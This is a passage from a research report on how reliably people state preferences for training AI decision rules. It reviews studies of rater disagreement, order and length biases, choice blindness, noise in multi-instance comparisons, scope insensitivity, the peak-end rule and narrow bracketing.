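People can also disagree with each other while each stays consistent, so low agreement doesn't have to come from erratic answers. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were, rather than which they preferred, on a five-point scale. When they saw a pair again after a long delay, in reverse order, their ratings never moved by more than one point. Yet agreement between annotators on overall similarity was only 0.37 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

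The kidney data allow a rough comparison of the two sources of disagreement. Boerstler and colleagues trained a model on each session of each participant and used it to predict the choice for every possible pair of patients. In the larger study, two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of pairs, and models of different people agreed on about 73%. When the researchers simulated participants who followed a fixed rule without error, models from different sessions still agreed on only 89% of pairs, because 60 answers are too few to fit a model precisely. More than half of the apparent inconsistency within a person therefore came from fitting the models. The models used to compare different people drew on all sessions and so had more data, which means the difference between 80% and 73% probably understates how much people's values differ.

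Agreement tends to be higher when researchers specify what to look for. For *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026), three annotators compared pairs on four set criteria and chose among four labels. All three gave the same label to 70 of 100 items. This shows that people can apply criteria consistently, but the researchers chose the criteria, which may not match what the annotators themselves value.

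Averaging over more people also makes results more reliable. Broukhim and colleagues had 94 people rate chatbot responses from 1 to 100, some as text and some as audio. They report the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of variation in ratings that comes from differences between the responses rather than the raters. For a single rater it was 0.24 for text and 0.31 for audio, which is poor by the usual standards. For the average of about nine raters it rose to 0.74 and 0.81. But averaging over people removes their differences in values along with their noise, so a learner has to repeat questions to the same person to learn that person's utilities.

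### Order, length and medium

A researcher can look for bias by changing something that should not affect the answers and seeing whether it does. Wu recounts an experiment by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. People preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and none mentioned position as a reason.

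In the experiment by Broukhim and colleagues, participants saw or heard two responses in sequence, in an order that varied between participants. The second response scored about 2.6 points higher on the 100-point scale. This is close to the average difference between responses that text raters called a tie (3.3 points), and far below the median difference when they declared a winner (34 points). An order effect of this size would change the outcome of some close comparisons and few others. Varying the order cancels the effect in an average over many raters, but does not remove it from individual answers.

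Longer responses also got higher ratings. For the same increase in length, ratings rose by 4.9 points in text and 3.5 points in audio, a difference that was only just statistically significant. Part of the rise may be justified, since a longer response can contain more useful information. But the words were the same in both media, so extra information can't explain why length mattered more in text. Broukhim and colleagues suggest that readers, unlike listeners, can see at a glance how long a response is, and may take length as a sign of quality. Listeners may also have reasonably marked long responses down because a long recording takes up more of their time.

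When Broukhim and colleagues compared average ratings, text and audio raters preferred the same response on only 53 of 100 prompts, about the rate expected by chance. Some of this disagreement is noise, since two separate panels of text raters would not always agree either. But a statistical model that let the effect of audio vary from prompt to prompt fitted the ratings significantly better than one that did not. The two groups preferred different responses on 68% of the prompts that made sense only in light of the earlier conversation, compared with 35% of the others.

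Neither group was clearly wrong, since people may want different things from a response they hear than from one they read. The difference becomes a bias if a learner uses comparisons of written responses to choose a decision rule for a voice assistant.

### Flattery, confidence and the state of the rater

There is less evidence about other suspected biases. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) cites an analysis of existing preference data by Sharma and colleagues, in which people were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's views. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk do not give the size of the effect. A confident tone might also sway people, but neither Broukhim and colleagues nor Wu varied how confident the responses sounded.

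Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk focus mainly on the condition of the raters. They suggest that raters under sustained stress, for instance from reading about abuse or self-harm all day, may start to prefer responses that offer immediate comfort. In one of their examples, stress makes raters 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting response, and stressed raters give 20% of the answers. This raises that response's overall share of choices by 3 percentage points, however many raters there are.

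Shared working conditions could also make raters' errors similar, and more labels would then reduce the noise much less than if the errors were independent. For example, if 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and the correlation within each group is 0.1, the average of their answers is only as precise as the average from about 48 independent raters.

These figures are illustrations, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present their work as a hypothesis with a plan for testing it. The evidence of psychological strain comes mostly from content moderators, who screen violent and abusive material, rather than from people who compare chatbot responses. Broukhim and colleagues found no drift in ratings over 20 trials, but they had removed distressing material in advance, so this is a weak test. A proper test would need records of what each rater had seen before each answer, which are rarely available.

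Simulated biases need the same caution. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, simulate well-known reasoning errors, such as judging a detailed story more probable than a part of it. By default, the biased response wins against the correct one three times out of four in their training data. They chose this ratio to test a correction method, so it doesn't estimate how often real raters make these errors.

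### Explaining a choice one did not make

Wu's experiment suggests that asking people to explain their answers would not work well as a way to catch errors. Each of the 50 participants compared 20 pairs of chatbot responses. After some choices, a new page showed only the selected response and asked why it was better. For four of the 20 pairs, the page instead showed the response the participant had rejected, under a heading that presented it as their choice.

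Participants pointed out only 18 of the 200 switches (9%), and 39 of the 50 people missed all four of theirs. Psychologists call this *choice blindness*. They first found it with photographs of faces, where 87% of switches went unnoticed at the time.

Both responses in one of Wu's pairs answered the question of why Lucifer is called the morning star. A participant chose the response that explained the connection with the planet Venus. The next page showed the other response, which wrongly describes Lucifer as a planet and the brightest object in the sky after the sun and moon. The participant praised this response as specific and accurate.

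This kind of invented justification was not the most common reaction, however. Wu used language models to classify the explanations, with manual checks:

| What the explanation referred to | Cases out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Nothing specific to either response | 71 |
| The response the participant had really chosen | 69 |
| The switched response | 42 |
| The switch itself | 18 |

In the 69 cases, people seem to have remembered what they liked about their original choice, even though a different response was in front of them. Some others may have noticed the switch and said nothing, since nine people who never objected during the task described the switch in a questionnaire afterwards.

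The experiment only partly supports Wu's conclusion that annotators' preferences are not the stable internal states that RLHF assumes. It shows that people often fail to notice or report a change to their answer, but not that the original answer was wrong or that they would have answered differently if asked again. Ordinary annotation software records the original choice without switching it, so a learner should not treat the 91% rate of unnoticed switches as an error rate.

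The experiment casts doubt on confirmation as a safeguard, and so do the kidney data. In their larger study, Boerstler and colleagues followed each choice with a message that named the selected patient and offered the chance to go back. People went back in fewer than 2% of cases, even on the controversial pairs, where 12% to 14% of their answers differed from their usual choice.

### What a forced answer conceals

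Some of this inconsistency may come from people who had no settled answer. In the kidney studies by Boerstler and colleagues, participants had to choose between the two patients. *Indecision Modeling* (2020) used similar dilemmas to study indecision, which earlier work on kidney allocation had not addressed. In the 2025 interviews, four people said they needed more information before they could make a firm judgment, but a forced comparison would have recorded a choice from them like any other.

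*Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* distinguishes two reasons a person might be undecided, indifference and conflict, and illustrates them with a runaway trolley. If the trolley can spare either an old sandwich or a plastic bag, most people are indifferent because they have no reason to care which. If it can spare either a thousand strangers or the person's own mother, the person may be conflicted, with strong reasons on both sides and no way to settle between them.

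A person pressed to answer might choose at random both when indifferent about a sandwich and when torn about their mother. The answers then split evenly, which under the Bradley–Terry model implies that the options have equal utility. The estimated gap is therefore close to zero, which implies that it makes no difference which option a decision rule picks. That is right for the sandwich, but someone torn about their mother may well object to a rule that gives her case no more weight than the sandwich's.

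A person might also deal with conflict by habit, for instance by always following the same priority. The learner would then infer a clear preference where the person feels none, and asking again would not expose the error because the answers would be consistent. In simulations for *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, dealing with conflict by habit or at random reduced accuracy greatly on some measures and modestly on others. The respondents were simulated, so the results don't show how often real people behave this way.

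Some people can't answer because the question leaves out what they need to know. Suppose someone wants the trolley's decision rule to spread harm fairly across groups. Whether they would spare a group in one case depends on how the rule treats that group in all the others, and an order-1 query doesn't include that information. They have to guess, and if their guess changes from day to day, their answers will look noisy even though their view of the whole rule hasn't changed. A query that spans several instances would give them some of the missing information, but they would also have more to judge at once.

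## Do answers become noisier as a comparison includes more instances?

To answer a query of order 10, a person has to make ten judgments and total them, instead of making the single judgment that an order-1 query requires. Each step can introduce error, so we should expect the total to be noisier. But the margin between the two lists can also grow with the number of instances. If the noise doubles and the margin quadruples, the person will be wrong less often.

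Many response models, including Bradley–Terry, do not account for answers becoming noisier as a comparison includes more instances. In *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making*, Zintgraf, Roijers and colleagues (2018) assume a random error with the same variance for every option.

### Three ways the noise could grow

Suppose a person answers a query by sensing each utility gap, adding up the gaps on each side and comparing the totals. The person senses each gap with a random error that has standard deviation σ.

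If the errors are independent, some gaps seem too large and others too small, so the errors partly cancel. The variances of independent errors add, so if each error has variance σ², the total error over k instances has variance kσ² and a typical size of σ√k. Under this *square-root law*, four times as many instances produce twice as much noise.

But the errors may not be independent. Someone who overrates one postbox today will probably overrate the others too, so an error of e about one postbox becomes an error of 8e about eight. The noise then grows in proportion to k, the number of instances. The same *proportional law* holds if the person forms a single impression of each side, with an error that is a fixed percentage of its size. This law is the more natural one for Comptron, which fills its queries with copies of two instances, because the person can misjudge only two gaps and the copies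 multiply both errors.

Even a weak correlation between errors makes the total much less accurate in a long query. If the errors about any two postboxes have a correlation of 0.1, the typical error in the total for ten postboxes is 4.4σ, compared with 3.2σ if the errors are uncorrelated. For a hundred postboxes, it is 33σ instead of 10σ (own calculations).

The person may also have a *limited capacity* and weigh only some of the instances. If chance determines which ones they notice, their answers will vary from one occasion to the next. (If they always overlook the same kind of instance, the error is a bias.)

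Ann's case shows how much the law matters. She answered incorrectly about 30% of the time when comparing two stop signs with eight postboxes. The table gives her predicted error rate for two queries with forty images each. The limited-capacity predictions assume that she weighs ten randomly chosen images out of the forty, as accurately as before. All the figures are illustrative calculations.

| How noise grows | 8 stop signs against 32 postboxes (7.2 against 6.4) | 7 stop signs against 33 postboxes (6.3 against 6.6) |
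|---|---|---|
| Square-root law | 15% | 35% |
| Proportional law | 30% | 42% |
| Limited capacity of ten | 44% | 47% |

The first query has the same proportions as the original but four times the margin, so Ann does better under the square-root law, equally well under the proportional law, and worse under limited capacity. In the second query, the totals are closer relative to their size, and she does worse under all three.

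### Comparing sums of numbers

Mezzadri and Woodford (2026), in *Sources of imprecision in integrated value comparisons*, ran an experiment that resembles a higher-order comparison but uses plain numbers. They showed 112 people seven pairs of numbers in quick succession. The left-hand numbers formed one sequence and the right-hand numbers formed another. Participants then judged which sequence had the higher average. Both sequences had seven numbers, so this was also the one with the larger sum. Participants earned more money for better answers.

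In the difficult trials, each sequence contained one number from each of seven bands between 12 and 88, which kept the totals close. The researchers varied how they paired the numbers. In the matched condition, numbers from the same band appeared together, so all the differences were small. In one of the shifted conditions, one sequence had the slightly larger number in six pairs and a much smaller number in the seventh.

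Participants were right 74% of the time in the matched condition and only 52% to 53% in the shifted ones, barely better than chance. These figures leave out six people who did badly on easy trials. People who saw each pair for 0.9 seconds were right 64% of the time, against 63% for those who had half a second, a difference that was not statistically significant.

The pairing did not change the sums, so people can't have totalled each sequence separately and then compared the totals. They must have compared the numbers pair by pair. If people do the same with decisions, the noise in their answer will depend on the individual gaps as well as on the difference between the totals. Large gaps in opposite directions would make a query hard even if that difference stayed the same.

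Mezzadri and Woodford tried several explanations, including a proportional error model, in which each pair adds its own independent error and larger differences bring larger errors. Despite its name, this model follows the square-root law when a query repeats the same pairs, because the errors are independent. They also adapted a model by the economists Cassidy Shubatt and Jeffrey Yang, in which the noise depends on all the differences together and follows the proportional law. After they added a term for distorted differences to both models, the two fitted the data almost equally well. Every trial had seven pairs, so the experiment offers little evidence about which law holds when the number of pairs changes.

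The added term matters because some of the errors were bias rather than noise. About half the participants gave large differences too little weight, and some came close to choosing whichever sequence won more pairs, which is Ben's habit of counting. Underweighting large differences pushes answers in a consistent direction, but a tally of right and wrong answers doesn't reveal this, since the sequence that wins more pairs has the larger sum only about half the time.

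A rough calculation suggests that noise could still account for most of the drop. Shifting the pairs by one band makes the sum of the absolute differences about five times as large. If noise grows in proportion to that sum, accuracy should fall from 74% to about 55%.

Limited capacity is also a possible explanation. Missing one pair matters little in the matched condition but can reverse the answer in the shifted condition. Mezzadri and Woodford let earlier and later pairs count differently in their models, but did not test a model in which people skip pairs at random.

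When the researchers grouped participants by their answers alone, they found two groups, of 54 and 52 people. Many people in one group gave large differences slightly too much weight, while everyone in the other gave them too little. In both groups, most people's answers were noisier when the differences were larger. A learner that fits one noise law to everybody may therefore get the noise roughly right but miss how people differ in the weight they give large differences.

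### Phone plans and lotteries

Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, propose that a comparison is hard when large advantages on one side offset large advantages on the other. They measure the ease of a comparison by a ratio:

ease = difference between the totals / sum of the sizes of all the individual differences

The ratio is 1 if one option is at least as good in every respect, and falls toward 0 as the options' advantages cancel out. We can calculate it for the queries about road signs by treating each instance as one respect in which the lists differ.

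| Query | Calculation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| One stop sign, right or wrong | 0.9 / 0.9 | 1 |
| One stop sign against one postbox | (0.9 − 0.2) / (0.9 + 0.2) | 0.64 |
| Two stop signs against eight postboxes | (1.8 − 1.6) / (1.8 + 1.6) | 0.06 |
| Eight stop signs against 32 postboxes | (7.2 − 6.4) / (7.2 + 6.4) | 0.06 |

An order-1 query with two possible decisions always has the highest ratio, because nothing on the other side offsets the gap. A higher-order query that includes a tradeoff has a lower ratio. Comptron makes its queries even harder by looking for the point where the two sides balance. In the earlier example with k = 16, its last query compared 2.4 with 3, which gives a ratio of 0.11.

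The last two rows have the same ratio because adding images in the same proportions multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor. The model therefore predicts the same error rate for ten images as for forty, as the proportional law does.

To test the measure, Shubatt and Yang asked people to choose the cheaper of two phone plans for an imaginary customer whose data use they knew. The plans had two to four kinds of cost, such as a monthly fee and a charge for data, so the task was mostly addition. Participants made 50 choices each, ten of them repeats. When one plan was cheaper in nearly every respect, about 5% of the repeated choices changed. At the lowest ratios, more than four times as many did. The relationship remained after the researchers accounted for the difference in total cost, so close totals alone don't explain it.

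They found a similar pattern in existing data on choices between lotteries, which covered nearly 10,000 problems and over a million decisions. When a problem was repeated, people changed their choice 16% of the time for the easiest problems and nearly 30% of the time for the hardest. These data are relevant because Bhatia and colleagues showed that a higher-order comparison is formally a choice between lotteries.

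These shares correspond to error rates of about 3% for the easy phone plans and at least 11% for the hard ones, under the formula used earlier for repeated chatbot comparisons. For lotteries, the rates are about 9% and 18% (own calculations). People repeated the lottery problems immediately, so some may have remembered their first answer, in which case the true error rates are higher than these estimates.

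These results support the idea that noise grows with the amount at stake on both sides, but they don't isolate the effect of the number of items. The phone-plan figures combine plans with two, three and four costs. Shubatt and Yang's model predicts that spreading the same net advantage over more attributes can make a choice harder. If one option scores 10, 7 and 9 on three equally important attributes and the other scores 3, 15 and 5, the first is better by 3 and the ratio is 0.16. If the first option instead scores 3, 14 and 9, it is still better by 3, but the options differ on only two attributes and the ratio is 0.6.

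In the model, choices between two options are noisy but unbiased, so the right answer remains the more likely one. This fits Bhatia and colleagues' assumption that error rates stay below one half, though they can come very close to it. Valuations of a single option, by contrast, can be biased. Shubatt and Yang compare their work with Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber's (2023) model, one of several in which mental limits pull a person's valuations toward an intermediate value.

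Other theories assume that complexity adds noise. In *A distance-based theory of lottery complexity* (2026), a more complex pair of lotteries has a larger noise scale, so choices are closer to 50/50 for the same difference in value. The paper presents this as a modelling assumption, so it is not further evidence that complexity adds noise.

### Surveys with many options

Economists who study demand for goods such as campsites often ask people to choose among several options with different prices and features. They analyse the answers with a version of the Bradley–Terry model for more than two options. This model multiplies utilities by a factor, like the 5 used for the road signs, and a smaller factor means noisier choices.

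Swait and Adamowicz (1999), in *Choice Environment, Market Complexity and Consumer Behavior*, let this multiplier depend on the complexity of the choice. They measured complexity by *entropy*,

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …),

where p₁, p₂ and so on are the predicted probabilities that a person picks each option. Entropy is zero if one option is certain to win, and about 1.1 if three options are equally attractive. More options can raise it, and so can more evenly matched ones.

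Swait and Adamowicz applied the model to ten datasets of 567 to 13,955 choices each. Complexity had a statistically significant effect on noise in eight of them. In four of these, on commuting, couriers, apartments and orange juice, noise was highest at moderate complexity. In the other four, on yogurt, moose-hunting sites and campsites in two regions, noise fell steadily as complexity rose. They suggest that people may have tried harder when the choice was difficult, or that the errors shrank because the options had become so similar.

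Swait and Adamowicz's earlier paper, *The Effect of Choice Environment and Task Demands on Consumer Behavior* (1996), pooled six surveys and instead found that noise was lowest at moderate complexity and higher at both extremes. Both papers include surveys about moose hunting and orange juice, but the earlier one weighted all attributes equally when calculating entropy, while the later one used weights estimated from people's choices. This change may have contributed to the reversal. Some of the apparent noise may also come from differences in taste, because the 1999 model assumes that everyone in a survey has the same tastes.

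Other survey research does find more noise with greater complexity, including a 1995 study by Marisa Mazzotta and James Opaluch that Swait and Adamowicz cite. DeShazo and Fermo (2002), in *Designing Choice Sets for Stated Preference Methods*, also examined how complexity affects the consistency of choices. Chung, Boyer and Han (2011), in *How many choice sets and alternatives are optimal?*, varied the number of options per question and the number of questions per survey.

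None of these changes is the same as raising k. Adding a fourth campsite gives the person another candidate for the same trip, like a fourth response to the same prompt. Adding an attribute is more like raising k because it gives the person one more difference to weigh, but all the attributes still describe one purchase.

The surveys also show that noise can change over a series of questions. In the 1996 paper, people who chose between plans for protecting caribou seemed to tire after three or four questions, while people who chose orange juice became more consistent over sixteen questions. If a learner sends a person all its small queries first and its large ones last, fatigue could look like an effect of k.

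### Evidence for limited capacity

People who take these surveys sometimes report that they ignored certain attributes. They may have had too little capacity to consider everything, but Contu's doctoral thesis on choice experiments considers whether they found those attributes less important. A model that used information on which attribute mattered most to each person gave the best fit and the best predictions. The distinction matters for a higher-order query because someone who gives a postbox little weight is reporting their utilities, while someone who never looks at it is not.

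Worse performance with more items does not prove that people run out of capacity either. *Are Performance Limitations in Visual Short-Term Memory Tasks Due to Capacity Limitations* (2014) includes simulations in which precision generally falls as the number of items rises to about ten, then levels off, even though the noise per item stays fixed. The simulated observers can lose precision because they wrongly expect the items to be related. Someone who expects every postbox in a query to matter equally could make a similar mistake.

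### When more items do little harm

Under the square-root law, a longer query can be easier if the average advantage per instance stays the same, because the noise in the average shrinks even though the noise in the total grows. This improvement probably has a limit, since a person who weighs a hundred images perfectly can still press the wrong button. In the mathematical model of *On the role of time in perceptual decision making* (2015), error falls toward zero as a person gathers evidence, but it levels off above zero if reporting the estimate adds more random error.

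People can also judge large sets without examining each item. In *Perception of visual numerosity in humans and machines* (2019), participants judged which of two arrays had more dots and were right 86% of the time on average, with individual scores between 66% and 93%. The researchers modelled the choice with the logarithm of the ratio between the two numbers. In such a model, 100 dots against 80 is as hard as 10 against 8, as the proportional law predicts. But every dot counts the same, so someone who judged road signs this way could see at once which list had fewer mistakes and still overlook how serious each one is.

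Extra items may also slow people down instead of making them less accurate. *Identifying relationships between cognitive processes across tasks, contexts, and time* (2019) reports three tasks in which the number of items varied from one to three. The number strongly affected response times in all three tasks, but reliably affected accuracy in only one. Practice may have hidden some of the difficulty of larger sets, because participants always started with the smallest. Mezzadri and Woodford's participants could not slow down while the numbers were on the screen, so their accuracy might underestimate what people can do at their own pace.

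### From numbers to decisions with different stakes

These experiments leave out much of the work in a higher-order comparison. Mezzadri and Woodford's participants could read every value on the screen, all in the same unit. Someone comparing road-sign mistakes has to judge how bad each one is before adding them up. The kidney studies show that people are often inconsistent even about one pair of patients, so the judgments that go into a query about ten such pairs would be noisier than a list of numbers.

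The errors in those ingredients may also be linked. If someone gives waiting time more weight today than last week, the change affects their judgement of every patient in the query whose waiting time differs from the alternative's. Those errors would not cancel as the square-root law requires, although they could offset each other if they favoured both lists equally.

These studies also used only seven pairs of numbers or four phone charges, far fewer than the 1,024 places in a very precise Comptron query. Neither Mezzadri and Woodford nor Shubatt and Yang measured how the error rate changes as items are added. An experiment could measure this by asking the same people queries of order 5, 10, 20 and 40, always with one stop sign for every four postboxes, and repeating each query on different days. Error rates should fall with order under the square-root law, stay level under the proportional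 law, and rise once people start to overlook images. Repeating the experiment with different images in every place, and then with copies of only two images, would show whether errors cancel more when the instances vary.

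## Which systematic errors appear when people judge many instances together?

A person who combines utilities wrongly can be wrong nearly every time, like Ben, who counts mistakes. Bhatia and colleagues assume that people compare totals, but psychologists and economists have found several situations in which people judge a collection by something else, such as its average or its worst moment.

Few of these researchers used anything like a comparison query. Most asked for prices, ratings or separate choices, and people sometimes answer differently when they see two options side by side, as they would in a query.

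### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil in 1989, Exxon expected officials to value the damage by *contingent valuation*, a survey that asks people how much they would pay to protect something. The company hired researchers to test whether such answers are accurate. One of them, Kevin Boyle, writes that Exxon did not influence which topics they chose or how they ran the studies, but that the team knew its findings might be used in court.

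Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992), in *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, asked visitors to two shopping malls in Georgia how much they would pay, through higher prices, for wire nets to keep migrating waterfowl from dying in ponds of waste oil. The nets would save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds, depending on the version of the questionnaire, and about 400 people answered each version. The researchers set aside 29% of the answers, mostly because people gave no amount or objected to the question. The remaining answers averaged $80, $78 and $88, and the median was $25 in all three groups.

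If people valued every bird equally and paid accordingly, the third group would have offered 100 times as much as the first. An exponent a can express how far they fell short:

stated value = constant × nᵃ

Here n is the number of birds. An exponent of 1 means that the amount people would pay is proportional to n, and an exponent of 0 means that it doesn't depend on n. The averages from the malls give an exponent of about 0.02. Kahneman and Jack Knetsch suggested that results like this arise because people pay for the moral satisfaction of contributing to a good cause, which depends little on how much the contribution achieves.

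The main critic of this conclusion, the economist Richard Carson, points out in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope* (1997) that the questionnaires also described the three numbers as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the bird population. Someone who paid attention to the percentages would have seen three small amounts. When Carson left the highest and lowest answers out of the averages, he found a significant relationship, with payments rising from about $47 for a negligible share of the population to about $64 for 2% of it. He still concedes that the study is evidence of insensitivity if one accepts a quick survey in a shopping mall.

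David Schkade and John Payne gave the same questions to 87 people who thought aloud as they answered. The average offers were $84, $62 and $122. A few very large offers strongly affected these averages, and without the two largest, the averages rise from $54 to $62 to $88.

Carson also lists more than 30 studies in which separate groups valued different amounts of the same thing, and the groups offered more paid significantly more. This refutes the claim that people always ignore quantity, but it doesn't show that they add up the value of each item, because a difference can be statistically significant and still be much too small. In a study of wilderness areas that Carson reanalysed, people would pay $29 on average to protect one area and $79 to protect all 57. The single area was one of the largest, with about a tenth of the total acreage. The exponents in the table are this report's own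 calculations from the averages.

| What people valued | Increase in amount | Increase in average payment | Exponent a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, mall survey | 100 times | 1.1 times | 0.02 |
| Birds, thinking aloud, without the two largest answers | 100 times | 1.6 times | 0.11 |
| Wilderness, by acreage | About 10 times | 2.8 times | 0.44 |

Economists disagree about how large the increase should be. In *Adequate responsiveness to scope in contingent valuation*, Desvousges, Mathews and Train (2012) found only three studies that let them judge this, and concluded that people responded too little in all three. They recommend an adding-up test, in which one group values the whole and other groups value successive parts, each assuming the earlier parts are already in place. The parts' values should sum to the value of the whole. Chapman, Bishop and colleagues (2016), whose study was one of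 the three, replied in *On the adequacy of scope test results* that the critics had misread it. According to the OECD, contingent valuation remains controversial after thousands of studies.

The exponents probably exaggerate the problem for comparison queries. People have limited budgets, so someone who would pay $80 for 2,000 birds cannot pay $8,000 for 200,000, however much they care. Budgets don't limit the answers to comparison queries. These queries also show both numbers to the same person. Carson reports that people who value several amounts of the same thing almost always give higher values to larger amounts. Critics reply that these people only want to look consistent, but people in a survey about Mono Lake in California were evidently thinking about consequences and not just giving a higher figure for more water. They valued the first two rises in the water level highly and the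 third much less, because it would have toppled many of the lake's famous limestone towers.

Comptron's queries could still be vulnerable because they contain many copies of two images, and only the number of copies changes from one query to the next. Suppose a person gives n copies n^0.5 times the weight of one copy. Five misread postboxes should outweigh one missed stop sign, since their gaps total 5 × 0.2 = 1.0 and the stop sign's gap is 0.9. But this person's answer would not change until there were 21 postboxes (own calculation).

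### Broken plates

Adding something of value to a set can make people like it less. Hsee (1998) tested this with a dinnerware set of 24 intact pieces and a larger set that had the same 24 pieces, seven more intact ones and a few broken ones. People who saw only the smaller set judged it more favourably than people who saw only the larger set judged theirs. People who saw both together preferred the larger one.

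This is what would happen if people judged a set by the average quality of its pieces:

average = (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ) / n

If an intact piece is worth 1 and a broken piece 0, the smaller set has a total of 24 and an average of 1. The larger set has a total of 31, but if, for example, five of its pieces are broken, its average is 31/36, or about 0.86.

Averaging doesn't explain all of Hsee's results. People also valued seven ounces of ice cream in an overfilled cup more highly than eight ounces in an underfilled one. Hsee proposes that people who see an option by itself rely on whatever is easy to judge, even if it isn't what matters most. It is hard to say whether seven ounces is a lot, but easy to see that a cup is overflowing. Broken plates are also easy to notice, while few people know how many pieces a set should have.

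The result has held up fairly well. *Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition* (2025), a talk at a conference of the psychology society SIPS, reports a 403-person replication of three of Hsee's studies. In all three, people again favoured the option with less when they judged each option separately. The differences between groups were 0.99, 0.32 and 0.76 standard deviations, compared with 0.70, 0.74 and 0.97 originally. The evidence that people prefer the option with more when they see both was weaker, so a side-by-side display may not always restore the right order.

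Both lists in a comparison query have k places, so someone who averages over all k places will rank the lists in the same order as their totals. But a person who looks only at the mistakes and judges how bad they are on average can get the order wrong. Two missed stop signs have an average gap of 0.9. Adding a misread postbox lowers the average to 0.67, so the list with three mistakes would seem better than the list with two. Hsee's reversal suggests that few people would make this error if they saw both lists and the lists were otherwise identical. The error could be harder to notice when the lists contain different mistakes.

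### The worst moment and the last one

People often judge an experience that unfolds over time by its most intense moment and its end, a pattern called the *peak–end rule*. In a 1993 experiment by Kahneman and colleagues, participants held a hand in painfully cold water, at 14 °C, for 60 seconds. Another trial added 30 seconds during which the water warmed to 15 °C, which is still unpleasant. The longer trial involved more pain in total, but about two thirds of participants chose to repeat it rather than the shorter one.

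The rule replaces the sum over all moments with

remembered value = (value at the peak + value at the end) / 2.

Suppose the pain is 8 in each second of a 60-second trial, and a longer trial adds 30 seconds at 6 (invented figures). The total is 480 for the shorter trial and 660 for the longer one. But the peak–end average is 8 for the shorter trial and 7 for the longer, so people remember the longer trial as less painful. This average does not include duration, and Barbara Fredrickson and Kahneman found that people also largely ignored duration when they judged films.

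Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well*, combined the results of many studies of the peak–end effect. They found a large effect that held up under the conditions they examined and was stronger than the effect of how long an experience lasted or how it began.

The peak-end rule matters more for queries that a person reads, hears or watches from beginning to end, such as a long conversation or a recording of a robot, than for a grid of ten road signs, which has no last moment. If someone goes through a list one image at a time, the last image gets extra weight. A learner that shuffles the images before each repeat turns this part of the error into noise, because a different image gets the extra weight each time. Shuffling doesn't help with the peak, because the worst mistake in the list is the worst wherever it appears, and a person who follows the rule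 will give little or no weight to a second mistake of the same kind.

### Deciding case by case

Economists use the term *narrow bracketing* for deciding each case separately when the cases should be considered together. Amos Tversky and Kahneman gave a well-known example in 1981. They asked people to imagine facing two decisions at the same time and to choose one option in each:

| Decision | Safe option | Risky option |
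|---|---|---|
| Gains | A: gain $240 for certain | B: 25% chance to gain $1,000 |
| Losses | C: lose $750 for certain | D: 75% chance to lose $1,000 |

Most people prefer A when they think about gains and D when they think about losses, and 73% chose both. Together, A and D give a 25% chance of gaining $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. B and C together give a 25% chance of gaining $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750. B and C are $10 better whether the person wins or loses, but only 3% chose them.

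People who bracket narrowly make two decisions separately, choosing the best v(x₁) and the best v(x₂), when they should consider the value v of the combined result, v(x₁ + x₂). *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices* (Rabin and Weizsäcker, 2009) proves that almost anyone who does this will, in some pair of simple decisions, choose a combination that is worse than another available one for any attitude to risk. The exception is a person whose willingness to take a gamble doesn't depend on how much money they already have.

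Rabin and Weizsäcker repeated the 1981 experiment with real money, and 28% of participants chose the inferior combination. The share was higher in a survey with larger, hypothetical amounts. When the researchers presented the four possible combinations instead of two separate decisions, nobody in the laboratory made this mistake, and far fewer people in the survey did.

The 1981 experiment could not show how common narrow bracketing is, because someone can bracket narrowly and still happen to choose a good combination. *Revealing choice bracketing* (Ellis and Freeman, 2024) reports tests that distinguish people who consider each decision separately (narrow bracketing) from people who consider all the decisions together (broad bracketing). Participants invested money, divided money between other people, or shopped with payoffs set by the researchers. Depending on the experiment, 40% to 43%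 made choices that fitted narrow bracketing and at most 16% made choices that fitted broad bracketing. Many fitted neither perfectly. After adjusting for how much each theory rules out, narrow bracketing described 74% of participants best. In a 2023 version of the paper, broad bracketing described 13% best, and intermediate cases made up 6%.

Such a test could work as follows when people care about fairness. Suppose one decision has already given Eve four tokens more than Frank, and another lets a participant divide ten tokens between them. A participant who wants equal totals should give Frank seven and Eve three. One who brackets narrowly will give each five, leaving Eve four tokens ahead.

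*Narrow Bracketing in Effort Choices* proves that bracketing makes no difference to a person's choices exactly when their preferences are additive, that is, when U(X + Y) = U(X) + U(Y). Someone with additive preferences can decide each case separately and still reach the best overall result. The people in the 1981 experiment went wrong because they decided case by case even though the value they put on money wasn't additive.

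Narrow bracketing could still affect a higher-order comparison under additive utilities, in a different way. A person must choose one whole list, so they can't pick the better decision for every image. Someone used to deciding case by case may judge each image separately and then count which list won more often, as Ben does. This treats every utility gap as 1 instead of adding up the actual gaps. Narrow bracketing might also explain why some of Mezzadri and Woodford's participants came close to counting pairs, although the experiment did not test this.

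### One patient or a hundred

If utilities add up, copying an instance cannot change which decision is better. If treatment is better than no treatment for one patient, it must also be better for 100 identical patients, because the total gap is 100 times as large. In 1990, Donald Redelmeier and Tversky tested something close to this by giving physicians hypothetical cases that described either one patient or a group of similar patients.

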